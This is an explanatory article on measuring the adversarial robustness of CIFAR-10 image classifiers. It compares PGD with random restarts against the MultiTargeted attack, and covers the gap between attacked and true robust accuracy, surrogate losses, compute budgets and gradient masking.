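# MultiTargeted attacks and PGD with random restarts on CIFAR-10: the gap in adversarial accuracy and what it means for defence claims

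## What adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers test a defence for an image classifier by letting an attack alter each image in a test set within a fixed limit. Adversarial accuracy is the share of these altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. It depends on the attack as well as the classifier, because a weak attack causes fewer errors than a strong one. Many defences have looked good only under weak attacks, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong.

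Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks a network by following its gradients from many random starting points. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that targets one wrong class after another. The two attacks can give different scores on the same network, and interpreting the difference requires knowing what the score estimates.

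### The images, the classifier and the limit

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour images that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value at every pixel, so a classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

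The classifier uses those numbers to compute ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit.

The usual limit on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. Many papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and the limit then becomes 8/255, or about 0.0314. For an image $x$, the allowed range is

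$$S(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le 8/255 \ \text{ for every value } j\,\}$$

with the further condition that $x'$ is still a valid image. Papers write this limit as "$\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 8/255$", where $\ell_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single value. The choice rests on the assumption that so small a change leaves a frog looking like a frog, so a new label must be an error. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker.

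Real attackers don't have to obey a perturbation limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of limit highly restricted. They argue for using it anyway because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, still uses this setting in its evaluation, with ten CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

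White-box access means that the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute how each logit changes with each of the 3,072 input values. Both PGD and MultiTargeted need these gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small, easily replaced secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but may not rely on hiding the method. A network that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but a good score against an attacker without the weights is weak evidence of robustness because a white-box attack may still succeed.

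Without a defence, a CIFAR-10 classifier has essentially no resistance to such an attacker. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% after attack. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images in place of clean ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it up as a problem with two nested parts:

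$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the true class and $L$ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the attack does less damage, and training alternates between the two. For CIFAR-10, the attack used in training was PGD with 7 steps of size 2, under a total limit of 8.

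TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changes the loss to a weighted sum of two terms. The first rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the worst altered version PGD can find. Giving the second term more weight lowers accuracy on clean images. In their runs with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from about 91% to 82% as they raised the weight from 0.1 to 5.

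### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

What an evaluator would like to know is how many test images no allowed change can break. Write $z_i(x')$ for the logit of class $i$ on the altered image $x'$, and define the margin as the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

$$m(x', y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')$$

A positive margin means that the network gets $x'$ wrong. An image is robust if the margin stays below zero everywhere in $S(x)$, a condition that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states with the signs reversed. True robust accuracy is the share of robust images in the test set:

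$$R = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_k)} m(x', y_k) < 0\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since $S(x)$ includes the unaltered image, any image that the network misclassifies without alteration counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues split the total error into images that the network misclassifies unaltered and images that it misclassifies only after some allowed change.

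Nobody can find the maximum by trying every candidate. Even if each value must be a whole number, it has up to 17 settings (the original, eight above and eight below), which makes $17^{3072}$ candidates for a single image, a number with 3,780 digits. Some exact methods avoid trying every candidate, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in guarantees, notes that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, so nobody knows an exact method whose worst-case running time stays manageable as the network grows.

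An attack $A$ replaces the maximum with a search. For each image it returns one candidate $A(x)$ from the allowed range, and adversarial accuracy is the share of images whose candidate still gets the right label. Take a robust image. The network labels every point in $S(x)$ correctly, and $A(x)$ is one of those points, so the image survives. Every robust image therefore survives every attack, and

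$$\mathrm{Acc}_A \ge R$$

An image can survive an attack because the model is robust on it or because the search missed a harmful change. Adversarial accuracy counts both cases as correct, so it can overstate robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes telling the two cases apart by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. An attack that misses the planted example is too weak to support a claim that the defence is robust.

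Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the altered image lies within the limit and that the network mislabels it, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. In their example, a system fails on one random input in a billion, and a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Gradients make the search far more effective than random trials, but a failed gradient-based attack still doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

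Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that adversarial accuracy measured with a particular attack can err only in the defence's favour. A better attack would reduce this error, but more test images would not. Ordinary test accuracy is an average over a sample, so its error can fall on either side of the true value.

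### Slack

The error has a size, and a name for it will be useful. The slack of an attack on a given network is its adversarial accuracy minus the true robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{slack}_A = \mathrm{Acc}_A - R$$

It is the share of images that the attack could have broken but didn't. Uesato and colleagues define the same quantity using error rates and call it a model's obscurity to an adversary.

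The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 images and 0.01 points is one image. If a model classifies 5,000 images correctly under an attack but is robust on only 4,800, its measured adversarial accuracy is two percentage points higher than its true robust accuracy.

Because $R$ is unknown, so is the slack. A second attack on the same network does reveal part of it, because $R$ cancels:

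$$\mathrm{Acc}_A - \mathrm{Acc}_B = \mathrm{slack}_A - \mathrm{slack}_B$$

If attack $B$ leaves 50 fewer images correctly classified than attack $A$, then $A$ missed at least 50 vulnerable images. The gap between PGD and MultiTargeted is therefore the minimum amount by which the higher of their two adversarial accuracies overestimates the model's true robust accuracy. It doesn't show how many vulnerable images both attacks missed.

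Slack varies widely between evaluations. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues brought it below 10% with stronger attacks, so the original attack had more than 65 points of slack. Slack can also be tiny, and occasionally verification methods can prove that it is. These methods certify individual images as robust, and the certified share is a lower bound on $R$. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how certificates bound $R$ from below while attacks such as PGD bound it from above. RobustBench lists one small network with a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an attacked accuracy of 32.64%, so its slack is at most 0.4 points, or 40 images. It is the only one of the leaderboard's 99 entries with a provable figure, though, and it gets more than half of the unaltered test images wrong. For the larger networks that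 lead the rankings, evaluators mostly have to look for slack by attacking again.

Slack can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose their true robust accuracies are 48% and 49%. If the attack overestimates the first by three points and the second by one, they score 51% and 50%, and the weaker defence appears stronger.

### The two public challenges

The cleanest comparison of PGD with MultiTargeted comes from two contests in which researchers attacked a network that stayed the same throughout.

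Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) opened the MadryLab CIFAR-10 challenge in July 2017, with a network they had adversarially trained at the limit of 8. The contest was black-box at first: they published the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret, so entrants had to build their attacks on other networks and hope that the altered images would also fool the hidden one. The organisers also posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, which committed them to that network in advance. On 10 December 2017 they released the weights, stopped taking black-box entries and started a white-box leaderboard on the same network.

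An entry was a single array of 10,000 × 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, containing one altered version of each test image. Every value had to lie between 0 and 255 and within 8 of the original. The organisers ran a script that checked these conditions and then measured the network's accuracy on the array, and the entry with the lowest accuracy ranked first. An entrant could run an attack hundreds of times on each image and submit whichever version had worked. The posted rules didn't limit computing time, and they encouraged entrants to disclose their methods but didn't require it. Leaderboard positions alone therefore don't show how two attacks compare at equal compute.

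The challenge also produced two similar networks whose scores are easy to mix up. The white-box leaderboard uses the network with the file name "secret". The other, "adv_trained", is an adversarially trained network that was released separately. Gowal and colleagues used "secret" for their leaderboard results and "adv_trained" to study how the number of target classes affects the attack.

The TRADES leaderboard works in nearly the same way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues published the weights of their CIFAR-10 network and the 10,000 test images, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. An attacker saves the altered images in one file and runs the supplied evaluation script, which computes the network's accuracy on them. The listed attacks include the team's initial entries and outside submissions dated June 2019 to August 2021.

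The leaderboard's limit is 0.031, which many papers, including Auto-ART, treat as equal to 8/255. Strictly, 0.031 is about 7.9 on the 0–255 scale, and RobustBench marks the models that use it. The smaller limit gives an attacker slightly less room, so adversarial accuracy may be a little higher at 0.031 than under the same attack at 8/255. Attacks on the leaderboard can still be compared with each other because they all use the same limit.

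Most leaderboards, including RobustBench, run a standard set of attacks on many networks. These two contests hold the network fixed and vary the attack, so $R$ is an unknown constant and any drop in the score reduces the slack by the same amount. Entrants could also tune their attacks on the images used for scoring. Each successful attack still proves that the network can be fooled on that image, so this tuning doesn't invalidate the result as it would in an ordinary machine learning test. However, the same settings might not work as well on a different network.

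## Running PGD with random restarts

PGD starts at a random point in the allowed range $S(x)$ and moves the image, step by step, in whatever direction raises a loss. (Strictly this is ascent, as Gowal and colleagues point out, but the name has stuck.) For one image $x$ with true class $y$, their version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point $x^{(0)}$ in $S(x)$, for instance by adding a random number between −8 and 8 to each of the 3,072 values.
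2. Run the network on the current point and compute the gradient of a surrogate loss, which shows how the loss changes with each input value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into $S(x)$: any value that has left its allowed range returns to the nearest allowed value.
5. Check the network's prediction. If it is wrong, store the altered image and stop, because the attack has broken this image.
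6. Otherwise repeat from line 2 until the run has used its $K$ steps, then restart from a new random point, up to $R$ times.

Lines 2 to 4 make up the PGD update. In its most common form it is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(k)}} \hat L(z(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\hat L$ is the surrogate loss, $z$ the vector of logits and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. Suppose a red value is 120 in the original image, which allows it to range from 112 to 128. If it currently stands at 127 and the step is +2, it would reach 129, and the projection puts it back to 128.

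The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step case of PGD. It starts at the original image and takes the largest step the limit allows, giving $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \hat L)$. Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks and was never a serious test of robustness. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

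Some papers use the names FGSM-20 and FGSM-1,000 for PGD with 20 and 1,000 steps, which is much stronger than plain FGSM. The basic iterative method (BIM, also called i-FGSM) is PGD without the random start, so an evaluation that lists both includes almost the same attack twice.

Widely used software got line 5 wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of a run even when an earlier point had fooled the network and the last one didn't. An evaluator using that code would count some broken images as robust. With restarts, an image counts as broken if any run breaks it, so the correct score combines the successes from all runs for each image. Averaging the accuracy over runs, or reporting only the run that broke the most images, gives a higher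 accuracy.

### The surrogate loss

The attacker wants a misclassification, but "right or wrong" gives no gradient to follow, because almost any tiny change leaves the prediction as it was. PGD therefore climbs a smooth substitute. The two usual ones are

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -z_y + \log \sum_{i} e^{z_i} \qquad\text{(cross-entropy)}$$

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i \qquad\text{(margin loss)}$$

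Cross-entropy equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true class. The margin loss is the margin $m$ defined earlier, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With ten classes, a value above $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees an error and a value below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct prediction, but anything in between can be either. At a point where the true class has logit 2 and all nine wrong classes have 1.5, the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 1.87. At another point, where the true class has 2, one wrong class has 2.1 and the other eight have −5, the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.75. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore rank the first point above the second, even though only the second is misclassified.

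A second problem is that the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. It is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients,

$$\nabla_x \hat L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

and when the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every weight is close to 0. The computer may then round the whole gradient to zero, and the image stays where it is. A defence can cause this just by producing large logits, since multiplying all ten by a constant changes no prediction but pushes $p_y$ towards 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated it on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD achieved little, until they divided the logits by a constant and the same attack worked far better. The margin loss avoids this particular failure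 because its two weights are always −1 and +1.

The choice of loss matters more on some networks than on others. Gowal and colleagues found the two losses about equally good on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. Croce and Hein compared them on 43 defended models, using PGD with momentum (a term that carries over part of the previous step). The average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Some of those models have unreliable gradients, which probably explains much of the difference. Cross-entropy is sometimes the stronger choice. On Mądry and colleagues' network, 30 steps on a margin-type loss left 46.8% accuracy, a point more than 20 steps on cross-entropy. Running both losses takes little extra compute and guards against choosing the weaker one.

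### Optimiser, step size and number of steps

The optimiser turns the gradient into a step. Mądry and colleagues used the sign function because it keeps the step the same size however large or small the gradient is, which makes the step size easier to choose. The main alternative is Adam, which averages recent gradients and scales the step separately for each input value. Gowal and colleagues got their most consistent results with Adam and found it less sensitive to the step size, although sign steps were more efficient on some networks, such as those with sigmoid units. Uesato and colleagues also preferred Adam because it tended to converge faster. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, considered the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack. They ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each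 defence needed.

The step size has to suit the number of steps. At the usual limit of 8, each value has a range 16 units wide, which takes at least 8 sign steps of size 2 to cross, or 20 of size 0.8. If the steps are too few or too small, the run ends before it has moved far, and if they are too large, it keeps jumping over the narrow region it needs to reach. A schedule that starts with large steps and then shrinks them can explore the range early and refine the result later.

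Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed how badly default settings can mislead. They tested logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits during training, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 16, twice the usual one. They first searched over step sizes and step counts, and then added restarts:

| Attack | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
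| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps of size 2, one start | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 400 steps of size 4, one start | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 400 steps of size 4, 100 restarts | 1.7% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing led by 11 points under the default attack but trailed by 5 under the strongest one. The default attack was hardly a fair test, because its 10 steps of size 2 could cover only 20 units of an allowed range 32 units wide.

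For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1. Their basic check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack breaks more images. They also argue that a defender gains nothing by assuming a small number of steps, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 but not 1,000. But running many steps doesn't prove that an attack is strong. In Croce and Hein's runs with a fixed step size, the loss levelled off after a few steps, often at a poor value, and the remaining hundreds of steps added little.

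Gowal and colleagues criticise the usual package of settings directly. Many papers use sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step size of about a tenth of the limit. Over a year of testing, they found this combination sub-optimal every time, on all the datasets and networks they tried. Their own starting recipe is:

- the margin loss;
- Adam with a step size of 0.1;
- a tenfold cut in step size after half the steps and another after three quarters.

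A 200-step run takes 100 steps at 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the allowed range is only about 0.063 wide, so the first phase can move values from one edge to the other. Gowal and colleagues stress that even these settings need tuning for each network.

The benefit of tuning PGD varies by network. On the TRADES network, the cited leaderboard figure for adversarial accuracy under FGSM-1,000 is 56.53%, while tuned PGD with 50 steps and 20 restarts lowered it to 54.05%. Both attacks use 1,000 gradient evaluations per image, so the 2.5-point difference comes from better settings and from dividing the steps among restarts. On the MadryLab network, tuning a 20-step attack with ten restarts lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.03 points, or three images.

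### What restarts buy

An attack with $K$ steps and $R$ restarts takes up to $K \times R$ gradient evaluations per image. With 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, that is up to 180,000 per image and 1.8 billion for the whole test set, but the attack can stop on each image as soon as one run succeeds. Gowal and colleagues know of no general rule for dividing limited compute between steps and restarts. They suggest tuning the loss, optimiser and step size with a single start, then using the remaining compute for restarts.

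Restarts help because different starting points lead to different peaks of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that rare higher peaks could exist. Mosbach and colleagues ran 10,000 restarts on individual images of handwritten digits, using a network trained by a related logit method, and found images that the attack could break only from rare starting points. Restarts usually matter less on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but ten of them still lowered accuracy under the MadryLab leaderboard's 20-step attack from 47.04% to 45.21%.

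The arithmetic is simple. Let $p$ be the probability that a single run from a random start breaks a given image. If the starts are independent, all $R$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, so

$$P(\text{at least one of } R \text{ runs succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^R$$

| Success rate of one run, $p$ | 10 restarts | 180 restarts | 1,000 restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
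| 0.01 | 10% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 16% | 63% |

Random restarts quickly break an image with $p = 0.1$, but an image with $p = 0.001$ will probably survive 180 restarts even though it is breakable. If the test set contains 100 such images, or one percentage point, the first 180 restarts break about 16 of them and another 180 break about 14 more. Doubling the compute therefore lowers adversarial accuracy by only about 0.14 points, so the curve looks flat while about 70 breakable images still count as robust. Gowal and colleagues saw PGD stagnate in this way on four CIFAR-10 networks and suspected the same cause.

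The probability $p$ depends on the image, the network and the attack settings. A better loss that raises $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 has about the same effect as running ten times as many restarts. If $p$ is practically zero for an image under the chosen attack settings, no feasible number of restarts will find an adversarial example.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, before tuning it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under 100 steps without restarts, so adding steps had almost no effect. The paper also reports an independent attack by Marius Mosbach with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, a test that is often hard to find in defence papers. This attack reduced accuracy to 52.9%.

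The 52.9% comes from 1,000 test images, and the 57.2% apparently from the full set. The drop of 4.3 points therefore combines the effect of the restarts with sampling error from the smaller set, which alone could easily account for a point or two. Still, the drop is a reason not to rely on the step-doubling check alone, since a run can converge from one start and miss an adversarial example that a run from another start would find. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the defence's 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the accuracy of the ordinary adversarially trained network, which had faced only the weaker attack.

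More recent papers use a flat restart curve as evidence that their attack was strong enough. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports only a marginal drop in accuracy with 1,000 restarts. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes reusing adversarial examples during training, evaluates with 40 steps and five restarts and finds that more steps or restarts lower accuracy only slightly. The 1,000-restart result is much better evidence, because five restarts have only about a 5% chance of breaking an image with $p = 0.01$. Accuracy would therefore barely drop between one restart and five even if there were many such images. Neither curve can rule out images that the attack almost never breaks with the chosen loss.

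### Signs of a badly run attack, and gradient masking

A reader can often spot a weak attack from the reported numbers. If doubling the steps still lowers adversarial accuracy, the attack hadn't converged. If switching to another loss lowers it, the first loss was a poor choice for the attack. If the attack's success depends strongly on the step size, the loss surface is probably rough and the reported setting may not be the best one. If a paper reports only one setting, the reader can't make these checks.

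Pintor and colleagues automated the convergence check. For each image, they track the best loss so far and flag the run if the last 10 steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement. They cite two published defences whose original evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

Sometimes the cause lies in the defence. Under gradient masking, a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can cause this. An operation without a proper derivative, such as rounding, makes the gradient missing or wrong, randomness in the network makes it noisy, and very long chains of computation make it vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

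A later CIFAR-10 defence kept only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made the output jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the image and ran 100 steps of PGD with it. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Restarts help little against such a defence, because the ordinary gradient is unreliable wherever the run begins.

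Gradient masking can also arise by accident. Uesato and colleagues cite the finding that adversarial training against a single-step attack can mask a network's gradients around the original image. This is one reason PGD starts from a random point near the image, so that it doesn't compute its first gradient at the image itself.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats a multi-step one;
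- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the changes fails to break every image;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none;
- a larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Any of these signs means that the attack needs fixing before its score is worth quoting, but their absence is weaker evidence that the attack is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences that mask their gradients show none of the signs. In Croce and Hein's comparison, very large steps, twice the limit, tended to work best on models that mask their gradients, so an attack that does best with such steps may be another sign of masking.

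Networks trained against multi-step PGD seem to have little of this problem. Uesato and colleagues attacked one with SPSA, which needs no gradients because it estimates the slope from the network's outputs at nearby points. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed in only 0.2% of cases. They call this far from conclusive, and SPSA could miss some of the same attacks as PGD, since both maximised the same margin loss.

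## Running the MultiTargeted attack, and why it finds what restarts miss

A random restart gives PGD a new starting point but keeps the same loss. MultiTargeted (MT) also changes the loss. Each run adjusts the image to raise one wrong class's logit above the true class's, and the next run targets another wrong class.

### The algorithm

For a target class $t$, the surrogate loss is the difference between two logits:

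$$\hat L_t = z_t - z_y$$

The margin loss is the largest of these differences over the nine wrong classes. MT drops the maximum and keeps one class fixed for a whole run. On CIFAR-10 the attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class $t$ and a random starting point in $S(x)$.
2. Take up to $K$ PGD steps that raise $z_t - z_y$, projecting back into $S(x)$ after each one.
3. Check the prediction after every step. If the network gives any wrong class, store the altered image and stop.
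4. Otherwise go on to the next wrong class, with a new starting point.
5. After all nine classes, begin again with the first, until each class has had $N_i$ runs.

Everything except the loss is ordinary PGD. Line 3 keeps the goal untargeted. A targeted attack towards "cat" succeeds only if the network predicts "cat", but an MT run towards "cat" also succeeds if the network predicts another wrong class, such as "dog". Whenever $z_t$ exceeds $z_y$, the network misclassifies the image, even if a third class has the highest logit.

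Gowal and colleagues ran MT on every network with the Adam settings they recommend as a starting point for PGD. They found MT less sensitive than PGD to these settings. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues ran MT with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class. They kept the altered image with the worst margin from all the runs, which gives the same score as stopping at the first success.

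Attacking every wrong class takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, which is practical, but 999 on a dataset like ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The top-$T$ shortcut attacks only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. They ranked the classes by the network's output on the unaltered image, attacked the highest first and stopped at the first success. Attacking the top three classes achieved 99.13% of the success rate of attacking all nine, in about a third of the time. Attacking the top five achieved 99.78% in just over half the time.

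The attack broke roughly half of the 10,000 test images, so the missing 0.87% comes to about 45 images. The gap between PGD and MT on the public challenge networks is about the same size. Three classes can be used for a quick check during training, but a published CIFAR-10 score should cover all nine.

Gowal and colleagues also combined the two attacks in PGD+MT, which goes through the nine logit differences and then does one run with the ordinary margin loss before starting the next round. They added this run because the margin loss sometimes works better.

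### Counting compute fairly

An MT attack with "20 restarts" usually means 20 per class, or 180 in all. Comparing it with PGD at 20 restarts would give MT nine times the compute. A fair comparison sets the gradient evaluations equal:

$$K_{\text{PGD}} \times N_r = K_{\text{MT}} \times N_i \times T$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of PGD restarts, $N_i$ the number of MT restarts per class and $T$ the number of target classes. At 1,000 steps per restart, PGD with 180 restarts and MT with 20 restarts for each of nine classes both use 180,000 gradient evaluations per image. PGD+MT uses 200,000, about 11% more, because it has ten losses instead of nine.

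Papers don't always give each attack the same compute budget. Gao and colleagues compared losses at 20 steps per run and report that cross-entropy broke 48.27% of CIFAR-10 images, the margin loss 49.13% and the per-class logit difference 51.36%. The logit difference needs a separate run for each target, so some of its 2.2-point lead over the margin loss comes from extra compute.

Uesato and colleagues likewise compared MT at 20 restarts per class with PGD at 20 restarts in total. But they also ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, which takes 100,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 36,000 for MT. That attack was slightly weaker than PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, so a shortage of compute can't explain why PGD was weaker than MT.

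The formula doesn't count the compute used for tuning. In their equal-budget comparisons, Gowal and colleagues chose PGD's optimiser, loss and step size by grid search for each network but kept MT's settings fixed, so any bias from this would favour PGD.

### A one-dimensional example

To explain why MT can win at equal compute, Gowal and colleagues use an "image" that is a single number and a linear classifier with three classes. Suppose an attacker may change the input by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, the true class is 0, and the two logit differences are

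$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

The first difference never exceeds −0.5, so no allowed change can make the network predict class 1. The second reaches +0.5 at $\delta = -1$, so the attacker can make it predict class 2. We call a wrong class reachable if some allowed change raises its score above the true class's, so only class 2 is reachable here.

PGD climbs the margin loss, which at each $\delta$ is the higher of the two lines. The lines cross at $\delta = 0$, so the loss is V-shaped. If PGD starts to the right of zero, small steps take it up to $\delta = 1$, where the prediction is still correct. If it starts to the left, they take it up to $\delta = -1$, where the input is misclassified. A random start falls on the left half the time, so two restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

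One of MT's two runs targets class 1 and fails. The other maximises $z_2 - z_0$, whose slope has the same sign everywhere, so it reaches $\delta = -1$ from any start and always succeeds.

Now make the second line steeper:

$$z_2 - z_0 = -6.5 - 7\,\delta$$

It still reaches +0.5 at $\delta = -1$, but the two lines now cross at about $\delta = -0.73$. PGD succeeds only if it starts to the left of that point, in a stretch 0.27 wide out of a total width of 2, so the chance per start is about 13%. Two restarts succeed about 25% of the time, which is the figure Gowal and colleagues give for their own harder variant. The chance per start also follows directly from that figure:

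$$1-(1-p)^2 = 0.25 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1-\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.134$$

To succeed with 95% probability, PGD needs $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.866 \approx 20.8$ restarts, or 21 in practice. MT still needs two.

The steeper example also shows a weakness in the top-$T$ shortcut. On the unaltered input, class 1 trails the true class by 1 and class 2 trails it by 6.5, so an attack on the top class alone would choose class 1 and always fail. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, proved that the easiest target for a linear classifier is the class with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient size. They measure perturbations by Euclidean distance, but that makes no difference here because the example has only one dimension. The ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$ for class 1, beyond the limit of 1, and $6.5/7 \approx 0.93$ for class 2, just within it.

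On ImageNet, a different ordering of the target classes led to successful attacks on classes that ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the evaluator can attack all nine wrong ones instead of choosing among them.

### Random linear classifiers

To test more than a hand-made example, Gowal and colleagues drew linear classifiers at random. They set the input to zero, allowed changes of up to 1, and drew all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. They treated the class with the highest logit at zero as the true class. They then measured how often PGD found a successful perturbation when one existed. MT always succeeds in these cases if it has one restart for each wrong class.

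In a million repetitions with three classes and two restarts, PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, and it succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. These figures imply that about half of the breakable cases had just one reachable class. The success rate is well above the worked example's 75% because in many random classifiers the unreachable class doesn't create a separate peak that could draw PGD away from the reachable class.

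With a linear classifier, each peak of the margin loss is the highest point of one class's logit difference. If every wrong class is reachable, every peak is an adversarial example, so PGD always succeeds. If only one of nine is reachable, PGD succeeds only when it ends at that class's peak, and it can get stuck at the others. In simulations with more classes, Gowal and colleagues again found that PGD did worse as the number of reachable classes fell.

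The MultiTargeted paper calls a small number of reachable classes the hallmark of a good classifier. If the same pattern holds for real networks, random restarts are least efficient on the images where a strong defence can be broken, and PGD may overstate the adversarial accuracy of a strong defence by more than that of a weak one.

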